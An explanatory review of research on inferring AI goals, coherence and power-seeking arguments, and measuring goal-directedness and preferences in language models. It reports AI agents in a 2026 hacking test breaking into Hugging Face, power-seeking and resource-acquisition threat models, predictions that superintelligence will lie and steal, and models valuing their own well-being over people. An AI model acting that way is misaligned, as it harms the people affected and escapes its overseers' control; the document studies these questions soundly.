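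One reply is that this argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and we could construct a rival pair in which the initial conditions are blank and the "laws" list every event. By Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, this pair is nearly as simple as the simplest one. But we don't usually conclude that preferring simple theories doesn't help us find laws.

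The reply has some force against the indifferent planner. The shortest way to write down everything that happens may be to state the real laws and initial conditions and calculate the rest, in which case the rival "laws" contain the real ones. If the shortest description of the robot's movements likewise consists of a map, a charger and a method for finding routes, the "indifferent" planner contains all three, and anyone who reads it will find the charger. The reply works only if planning for a goal is the simplest way to generate the behavior. That is plausible for the robot but much less clear for people, who may not have anything like a reward function in their heads.

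The reply doesn't help with the reversed pair, whose two explanations have the same parts with different signs. If a robot reliably reaches what it supposedly hates, it seems right to say that it wants to be there and that the two explanations differ only in wording. But some people who smoke every day sincerely want to stop, so what people reliably do isn't always what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length adds almost nothing to the indifferent planner's complexity, since it only has to run the policy. If we instead required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the copied reward in others.

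### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a language designed for the purpose, the reasonable explanation of a person's behavior could be the single symbol "0", while every other explanation could be enormously long. For any two programming languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

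Whether the constant matters depends on which descriptions we compare. Each new charger position adds 200 bits to the description with arrows and only 7 to the one with the goal, so if changing languages shifted the comparison by 500 bits in favor of the arrows, three more positions would make up for it. But the rational and reversed explanations differ by 2 bits however many positions there are, so a change of language could easily change which is shorter.

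The choice of language also matters when we attribute beliefs to a system. We might try to rule out strange priors, such as the belief that disaster will follow unless one twitches, by requiring the system to give more weight to simpler hypotheses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI weights every environment that a computer could simulate by its simplicity, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI's behavior can depend drastically on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure simplicity.

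Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which one environment is very simple. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, all rewards stop for good. Suppose the policy is to twitch, rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, and the agent gives this environment a weight of 0.91 and ordinary expectations a weight of 0.09. Doing anything else is then worth at most 0.09, because this environment would give it nothing. If the agent expects twitching to be worth 0.3, it will twitch. It will never discover its mistake, because this environment and an ordinary one look the same while it keeps twitching.

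Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent that cares only about a limited period, every policy is the only optimal one on some machine. There is also a machine on which all policies are equally good. Calling a robot optimal under a simplicity prior therefore excludes no behavior until we specify the machine that defines the prior.

Requiring a reasonable machine to be easy to translate to and from an ordinary one may not exclude the dogmatic machine. In our example, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most 4 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends partly on the length of the policy, which is short if the policy is to twitch. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they can simulate each other, and found that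 the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist.

This is a serious problem for the claim that simplicity alone determines what an ideal agent would do, but less of a problem for an experimenter. If someone forces the robot to roll and it keeps receiving rewards, it learns that the dogma is false. If it then goes back to twitching, it must have some other reason. A theorist could suppose that the robot expects disaster only after two departures, but would have to keep revising that assumption.

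### What can break the tie

One way to make goals identifiable is to assume that the system knows its environment. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior, usually makes this assumption. It rules out beliefs like the one that made it sensible for the rat in the maze to go against the lamp, so if the rat really does think the lamps are wired backwards, we will conclude that it dislikes food.

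Recent work hasn't removed the need for some such assumption. McGregor and colleagues (2025) say that a few methods infer rewards with only limited knowledge of the environment, but that none tries to infer both goals and beliefs from a policy alone. Levine (2026) says that recovering both from behavior is impossible even in principle without further assumptions. If we know one, we can sometimes work out the other. For example, theorems show that we can recover an agent's model of the world from competent behavior when we know its utility function.

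Watching the system in several environments can also help. A robot that always goes to its charger in the kitchen may want the charger or may just want to be somewhere warm. If we move the charger to the hall and the robot goes there, it wasn't seeking warmth. Earlier work showed that enough environments can settle such doubts, leaving only harmless ambiguities such as the scale on which we measure rewards. But this assumes that the robot acts optimally, that its goal stays the same, and that it knows about the move. If it still goes to the kitchen, it may want warmth or may not know where the charger is. And in every environment, the robot that hates its charger and plans badly will do the same as the one that wants it and plans well.

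To exclude that robot, we have to assume something about errors. A common assumption is that the system is noisily rational, so the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Better actions are then always more likely than worse ones, which rules out a planner that always does the worst thing. This assumption also lets us measure how much better one option is than another. If the robot goes to the charger nine times for every time it goes to the window, the charger's value is higher by log 9, or about 2.2, in units set by the amount of noise.

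This assumption fails when mistakes follow a pattern. If the robot has a sticking wheel that makes it drift to the left, we will conclude that it likes whatever is on the left, and more data will only make us more confident. People's mistakes also follow patterns, such as preferring smaller rewards now to larger ones later. Some researchers therefore include particular biases in their models and infer them along with the preferences. Others start with a noisily rational planner and let it change to fit the behavior, which requires only the weaker assumption that people aren't too far from noisily rational.

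Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions they didn't get from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions, together with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

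We can also look inside the system. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat hers, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her reward function in the second case is the exact negative of her reward function in the first, and she is rational in both.

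We might find out which it is by watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand, but only if we already assume that she pursues what she wants fairly sensibly. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether it calls when the estimate is high or when it is low. But this works only if the variable called "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. The parts of a human brain aren't labeled, so we would first have to find out what each one represents.

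## Does being capable make an AI system goal-directed?

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that any sufficiently capable system would have to be goal-directed, which roughly means that we could usefully predict its behavior from the outcomes it tends to bring about. If they are right, capability is dangerous however engineers build the system.

### The argument in steps

1. A highly capable system will avoid choices that leave it predictably worse off by its own standards.
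2. A system that avoids all such choices maximizes expected utility.
3. A system that maximizes expected utility pursues goals.
4. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so the system will try to acquire resources and stop people from getting in its way.

In a reply to Grace, Shah says he used to hear arguments like this fairly often. The writers people usually cite for them claimed something narrower. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would try to be rational, express their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change. But he defined an AI as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so he assumed step 3.

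Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the first two steps. He used money pumps to argue for consistent preferences. He also argued that highly optimized systems will look coherent to us, because the system could notice any mistake we could. Shah points out that Yudkowsky does say in one talk that the AI is programmed to care about certain things, but thinks listeners could easily miss that this is an assumption.

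### Shah's objection

Shah replied in 2018 that step 2 excludes no behavior, since even the twitching robot maximizes some utility function. If "maximizes expected utility" means only that, step 3 is false. If it means something stronger, step 2 needs a better argument. Williams accused defenders of the free-energy principle of similarly switching between two meanings.

Intelligence alone doesn't make an AI system goal-directed. Shah imagines a system that can predict the future very accurately and knows how to bring about different outcomes, but whose knowledge has no effect on what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but this is a fact about the people who build AI, and we can't derive it from axioms of rationality.

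He later explained the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to shorten a description. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, so we could describe a system by listing its choice from each pair. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Adding gambles makes the number of pairs infinite, but the theorem lets us describe all the choices with ten numbers. It doesn't restrict which ten numbers they are. A powerful AI would presumably be just as dangerous in a world without chance, where the axioms reduce to little more than transitivity. It would be surprising if we could show that a machine will take over the world merely because its preferences are transitive.

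The objection also weakens the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. A system maximizing this function might cause a stubbed toe, but a catastrophe would require a mistake about something much broader, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

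Ronny Fernandez writes in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* that Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Shah would still usually expect goal-directed behavior from a system that contains an explicit utility function and calculates how to maximize it, because a function that someone has written down has to be fairly simple, but many systems don't contain an explicit utility function.

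Shah gives Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without being goal-directed. It finds good routes but never tries to get more computers. One reviewer of his essay replied that Google Maps only searches a map that somebody gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world and learn from it that resources are useful. That seems right, but a system can know that money is useful for nearly everything without trying to get any. The reviewer's other point, which is harder to answer, is that if people follow a machine's plans without understanding them, it matters much less that the machine doesn't carry out the plans itself.

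Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and that the dominant approach of training large neural networks by reinforcement learning will probably produce them, so he wasn't arguing that AI is safe. He agreed with a reviewer's description of his essay as limiting which arguments for worrying are valid. Anyone who was sure of disaster because of the theorem should become less sure, but he doubts that many people were relying on it that heavily.

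### Caring about outcomes

A natural repair is to restrict what utility can depend on. In Yudkowsky's examples, someone trades apples, bananas and cherries in a circle, and we assume they care about which fruit they end up with, not about the trading. If the utility function covers only snapshots of the world, and more battery charge is better, then a robot that rolls in a circle back to its starting point has made a mistake, because it has used charge and gained nothing. On this reading, step 2 rules out some behavior. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, but its author later acknowledged a more favorable reading of them, without being sure it was the right one.

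But limiting preferences to snapshots of the world is too restrictive. People care whether a painting is the original, and a perfect forgery would look the same in a snapshot. As a compromise, one commenter on Shah's essay suggests allowing preferences about the future, including long stretches of it. The argument then fails only for a system that cares more about its immediate actions than about anything they lead to.

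Two robots that both twitch all day show the difference. One has motors connected to a random number generator, and nothing in it works to prevent a breakdown. The other tries to maximize the total amount of future twitching. A broken robot can't twitch, so this one has a reason to guard its power supply, build spare parts and perhaps build more robots. Step 4 applies only to the second robot, and how good a robot is at twitching doesn't determine which kind it is.

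### Pressure from within

Grace argues that the objection is only about outward behavior, but incoherence can also be internal. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. We could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence above all others. But if the assistant actually wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change and its makers have a reason to fix it. It may also lose out to more consistent competitors.

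Grace expects these changes to make a system more goal-directed. Suppose it will swap a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, in either direction. Someone can sell it a red ball for 15 and buy it back for 10, and it loses 5 blue balls each time. Grace thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start valuing that sequence of trades. Its goals would then be much the same as before, but it would waste less pursuing them.

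She distinguishes having goals weakly, when outcomes sometimes affect a system's decisions, from having them strongly, when the system pursues them consistently and effectively. Shah agrees that coherence could take a system from weak goals to strong ones, but he doubts the earlier step from being capable to having goals even weakly. Both think there may be no pressure on a system with no goals at all to become goal-directed, and neither claims to know how strong the pressure is on systems that already have some goals.

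But a commenter on Grace's essay points out that a system could stop losing blue balls with a simple fix for that particular trick, and would then be under less pressure to become consistent in general. It might refuse to sell a red ball for less than it paid. Most people similarly learn not to fall for particular sales tactics without ever working out consistent tradeoffs among everything they value.

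### Missing preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that a system must maximize expected utility or risk following a strategy worse than another one available to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes that preferences are complete, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

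For example, a robot might prefer a good charger to one with a frayed cable, but have no preference between either charger and a seat by the window. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because a robot that valued the good charger and the window equally would have to prefer the window to the frayed charger. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the window the same utility as both chargers while giving the good charger more than the frayed one.

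The robot can avoid being exploited by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Without this rule, it might give up the good charger for the window, then the window for the frayed charger, and end up with something worse than it had at the start. If it follows the rule, it refuses the frayed charger after moving to the window, and it doesn't need to decide how much the window is worth.

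Once the robot refuses the frayed charger, it behaves in that run as if it preferred the window. But if it had started at the window, without having had a good charger earlier, it might have accepted the frayed one. Giving the robot a utility function over histories would make step 2 true, but only in the sense in which it is true of any behavior. If we count only the three options as outcomes, step 2 rules out some behavior, but the robot is a counterexample.

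Thornley has suggested that engineers could use such gaps in a system's preferences. A system with no preference between shutting down now and later might not resist attempts to turn it off.

### Health points

In a reply to Grace, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that her claim about weak goals may well be true, but he doesn't know what it means, because nobody has explained what it is for a real system to maximize expected utility. Grace wants to locate preferences inside the system, but she describes a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favor some outcomes in many circumstances, so her account still depends on behavior.

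Ngo compares utility to the "health points" of characters in video games, who die when their points run out. Within a game, we could prove that having more points is always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that if doctors could prove that the best way to sort injured patients involved such points, and similar injuries took a similar number from everyone, it would be a great advance even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that this might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolism. He thinks people who use utilities to reason about how to build AI make a similar mistake. This seems a fair criticism of using the theorems to explain how a system works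 inside, but they may still be useful for describing what competition does to systems that keep losing things they value.

### How many goals favor resources?

Step 4 says that most goals lead to seeking resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares support it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* by assuming that extra resources would let the system achieve strictly more utility. Under that assumption, every optimal strategy uses those resources, even when they are in places the system doesn't care about, such as where people live. The robot with the random number generator isn't a counterexample, because the assumption doesn't hold for it: more resources wouldn't increase its utility.

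In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and his colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most goals, rather than for one particular goal. Suppose a robot can turn left into a closet, where it must stay, or right into a hallway, from which it can go on to a kitchen, an office or a workshop and stay there. The robot is very patient, so only the place where it ends up matters. If each of the four places has a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal for three quarters of goals. Turner treats gaining resources as a special case of keeping more options open.

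The three-quarters figure depends on how likely we take each goal to be. Suppose the closet contains the robot's charger, and there is a 90 percent chance that training has made reaching the charger its top goal. If its goal is random in the remaining cases, the robot will turn left with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925.

Whether the robot tends to seek resources also depends on what we count as an outcome. In the closet it can twitch left, twitch right or lie still. If we give random values to complete histories instead of places, three histories begin with the closet and three with the hallway, so the robot turns right for only half of the possible goals. Distinguishing outcomes this finely made it easy to describe the twitching robot as optimal, but it also removes the tendency to seek resources.

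Turner knew that the result depended on the distribution of rewards. He said that a version of it holds for any distribution, but that we can't tell in advance which final states the distribution will favor. He also knew that engineers don't choose rewards at random, but thought we could still learn a lot from the theorem about the pressures on an optimizing system. That seems right if we know nothing about the system's goals. If we know how engineers trained it, we should use that information instead of averaging over all goals.

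The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also assumed random desires, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and found a weaker tendency. Rational agents in his models lean toward choices that leave less to chance, keep more options open later and preserve their desires. He found no general lean toward self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that such tendencies give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

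Turner and Prasad Tadepalli acknowledged in a 2022 paper that a trained system need not be even approximately optimal. They extended the argument to other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the system's settings can easily redirect it from one outcome to another. This makes the result more relevant to real AI, but we still need to know how training chooses the settings.

### What training excludes

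In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky later commented under Shah's essay that Shah seemed to have completely missed how the argument works. He said that almost any training process that grades later outcomes will give low marks to strategies that go around in circles, much as evolution selects against organisms that waste energy. A system could conceivably have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would "crush out" such preferences. He said this was why the attack succeeded, and that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

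Another commenter answered that the argument has to show both that the system cares about outcomes and that a very competent system that cares about outcomes will seek resources. He agreed that training is a good reason to believe the first part, and said he strongly expects future AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume this part in the past without arguing for it.

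Much of the discussion that followed was about whether "coherence arguments" is the right name for a claim about training. The more interesting disagreement concerned a pretend stock market in a school, where the students don't care about making money and just want the prices to show funny numbers. One side said the market would be full of easy profits, so the coherence theorem would fail. The other replied that the students would soon run out of money and coherent traders would take over. Both claims could be true, since traders who lose money are forced out of a real market but usually not out of a classroom one. So we need to know whether the process that produces AI systems is more like a real market or a classroom one.

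Reinforcement learning is like the market in some ways. If it rewards a robot for reaching its charger quickly, rolling in circles first will reduce the robot's reward, and training will make the circling less common. But training acts only on mistakes that reduce reward during training. A robot that never meets a closed door in training may do anything when it later meets one, because a robot that would open the door and one that would circle in front of it would have received the same reward.

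A more general argument is that nobody could build a system that stores a separate response to every long history of readings. A system that receives one of two readings at each step can face 2³⁰⁰ histories after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system must therefore respond to most histories by some general rule, which excludes nearly all mathematically possible policies. But "always twitch" is a general rule too, so the argument doesn't show that the rule must concern outcomes.

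The attack is better evidence on this point. Most steps in such an attack are worth taking only for what they lead to, so these agents were pursuing outcomes during the test. This doesn't conflict with Shah's argument, because he never denied that training could produce such systems. But the attack doesn't show that the agents had goals that would have lasted beyond the test, or that money pumps explain their behavior.

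### Three reasons to expect it

Byrnes gives three reasons why someone might expect AI that cares only about results, and he thinks each points in the right direction. He calls them the external competition argument, the internal competition argument and the training argument. In the external competition argument, systems that let nothing get in the way of results would displace those that do, as in the stock market.

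A less familiar argument is that competition within a system could make it more goal-directed. Suppose a system mostly cares about outcomes but also has a few aversions to particular actions. It might work around those aversions, or remove them, for the sake of its other goals. People feel disgust at picking up insects, for example, but many are happy to pay somebody else to do it, and they might be glad to lose the disgust if it got in the way of something important. Shah is uneasy about arguments like this one that treat an AI as made of parts, and thinks we can't prove that the goal-directed part wins without assuming something about the other parts. A system might also want to keep an aversion, just as many people would refuse a pill that made them comfortable with cruelty.

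In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes predicts that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will by default lie and steal whenever it benefits from doing so. Byrnes also considers the objection that neither humans nor today's language models are like this. Part of the answer may be that language models still get most of their power from imitating people and much less from reinforcement learning, as Byrnes argued in another 2026 post. If so, their behavior is weaker evidence about systems that learn mainly by being graded on results.

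### Reward and goals

If training does make a system care about outcomes, they need not be the outcomes that the training rewarded. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a system without necessarily becoming something the system wants. We can see this in a very simple learner. Suppose a robot stores one number, θ, and rolls to its charger with probability

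p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

twitching otherwise. A standard training rule adds the reward times (1 − p) to θ whenever the robot rolls. At first θ is 0 and p is 0.5. After the robot rolls once and gets a reward of 1, θ is 0.5 and p is 0.62. After it rolls a second time and gets the same reward, p is 0.71. If we now stop giving rewards, the robot will go on rolling 71 percent of the time. The reward affected how much θ changed, but nothing in the robot represents reward or predicts it, so it makes little sense to say that the robot wants reward.

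A more capable system could learn to represent many things, including whatever usually came with the reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people use contraception and like ice cream, which didn't exist then. Yudkowsky sees this mismatch as a warning about training AI. A critic replied that people come to want ice cream only after eating it and finding it rewarding, so trainers could avoid the problem by not rewarding actions they don't want. The critic admitted that this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another trained model, whose exact standards its makers don't know.

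A system that understands it is being graded could also come to care about the grade. Turner's argument shows that training doesn't necessarily cause this, but doesn't rule it out.

A system may not pursue a single fixed outcome. People have many drives, which conflict with each other and change as they grow up. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that if advanced AI is like this, it may still seek resources, but perhaps in very different ways from a system whose final goals never change. To predict what such a system will do, we would need to know which outcomes it pursues, in which situations, and for how long. The theorems about utility don't specify any of these, and the training rewards give only weak evidence about them.

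## Can goal-directedness in AI systems be measured?

If we can't determine which outcomes an AI system pursues from the theorems about utility or from its training rewards, we have to test the system. We can measure how much better we predict its behavior if we assume it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this idea, which it takes from Dennett.

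### How much better does a goal predict?

A mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese on it. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where it is and goes one way. We start with a candidate utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. We don't want to assume that the mouse is any good at getting cheese, so for every average utility it could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves this average and is otherwise as random as possible. Here, that means going toward the cheese with probability

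p = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β measures how strongly the mouse responds to utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows, p approaches 1. This is the noisily rational model that researchers use to infer rewards.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The value of β that best predicts this is log 2, which gives p = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves is

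0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

If we assume that the mouse moves at random, every move has a probability of one half, and the average log probability is log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Ten such choices would allow a score of up to 6.9, because a longer run can provide more evidence.

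The score depends on which utility function we try:

| What the mouse does | If it wants the cheese | If it wants to be on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

So we can't say how goal-directed the mouse in the last row is without specifying a goal. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could distinguish the two, if we want to, by adding a minus sign.

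If we let the utility function depend on the mouse's own movements, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, just as every policy was optimal for the function that copied it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward other things, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. A score can also be misleadingly low if the system is strongly directed at something we didn't think to include.

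We can also search a large set of utility functions for the one that best predicts an agent's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a rewarded area without being blown off a cliff. When they enlarged the rewarded area, the agent's goal-directedness score for the true reward fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true one. An observer who relied on the best-fitting function would expect the agent to have no preferred destination if those squares were removed, when it would presumably go to the next nearest.

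### Do models use the abilities they have?

A mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have poor eyesight. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Shah is one of the authors. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its abilities − random performance).

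A weak system can therefore get the full score of 1 by doing as well as it can.

The study tested language models on simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements of a 9-centimeter block reduces the typical error from 0.9 centimeters to 0.3. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers had it estimate one block's height in a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that carefully every time. If random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated ones 17.4 and the model's real ones 16.6, its goal-directedness is (16.6 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or about 0.67.

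In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now old. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

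The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, and the ranking also held for most of them in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of the task. But the score relies on the assumption that a model does its best on the small task, and it covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly and keep its answers short, so a model that measures once may be using its abilities toward those goals instead of the tower.

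A model might also act sensibly on a mistaken understanding of its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both a model's behavior and its internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model departed from a shortest path more often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

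They then put keys in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another grid, with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal 71 percent of the time in that grid, compared with 76 percent in the same grid without the key.

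The grids without a door suggest that keys attract the model whether or not they are useful. Someone who had seen only the grid with the door would have concluded that the model had a single goal and sensibly fetched what it needed. Perhaps the model values keys slightly for their own sake, or perhaps it sometimes believes that a key must have a use. We can't tell which from its behavior in these grids.

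Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to read the positions of the agent and the goal from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the activity also carried information about plans several steps ahead, but afterwards it was mostly about the next move. If a probe shows that the model represents the goal in the wrong place, a wrong turn may be a reasonable move given that error. We could only guess at this kind of explanation for the rat that went against the lamp. But the probes are models too, and they can find only what they are trained to look for.

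### Preferences in language models

We could also ask a language model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They offered pairs of these to 23 models, which had to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

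Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models' preferences contained a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes. This result is informative because Mazeika and colleagues listed the outcomes in advance, and a model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its average utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

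The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accept that the preferences are consistent but question whether they motivate anything. The utilities they fitted for seven newer models predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

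If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, we would expect them to write better when those outcomes were at stake. Judges preferred the entries written under those conditions 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is no detectable difference. Telling the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so they had room to improve and the judges could notice when they did. The models wrote worse when the outcome was plainly harmful, which means they didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

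This is good evidence against reading the fitted utilities as goals that drive whatever a model does, but they may still influence some of its behavior. A translator who prefers one charity may translate equally well for another, out of professional habit or because she doesn't believe the sponsor's claim about who benefits. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. So to find out whether GPT-4o's ranking of lives matters, we should test it on decisions about who gets help, not on essays. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) has models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and finds that preferences inferred from these choices describe the models' later actions substantially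 better than the preferences the models state.

### Do models pass the economists' tests?

In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend and applied Afriat's test to its choices. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four kinds of decision, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But *Revealed Rationality* points out that these tests had only two goods and fairly few budgets. It also cites a 2025 finding that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

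Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investments. One option might have an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. Suppose a model values an investment at its expected return minus k times its variance. The two options are then worth 0.05 − 0.01k and 0.12 − 0.04k, which are equal when k is about 2.3, so a model that takes the safer option must have a higher k.

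A language model picks its next word by giving every word a score and choosing with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Buchanan and Foster show that this is mathematically the same as treating the scores as utilities and maximizing utility plus random noise. For a single question, every language model therefore maximizes a utility of this kind, whatever it answers. The claim rules out some behavior once we require the same utilities to hold across different questions. If a model chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1, those odds should stay the same when we swap the options' positions or add an option C that is worse than B in every respect.

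The models ranked the investments consistently, avoided options that were worse in every respect, and were all averse to risk. But moving an option to another position could change the value a model gave it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts rarely reversed a choice unless the model was nearly indifferent. It is therefore reasonable to predict that a model will probably choose the safer of two very different investments, but a precise estimate of how much return it would give up for safety may change if the question is reworded.

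Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also had six models estimate quantities such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. These are judgments about somebody else's preferences, but an assistant that books flights for people has to make them. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which reversing the order of the options or negating a statement made models' answers less consistent, and recommends combining many answers. But combining answers can also hide the inconsistency. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders will make it seem indifferent between all the options, which is true of its choices on average but doesn't help us predict any one of them.

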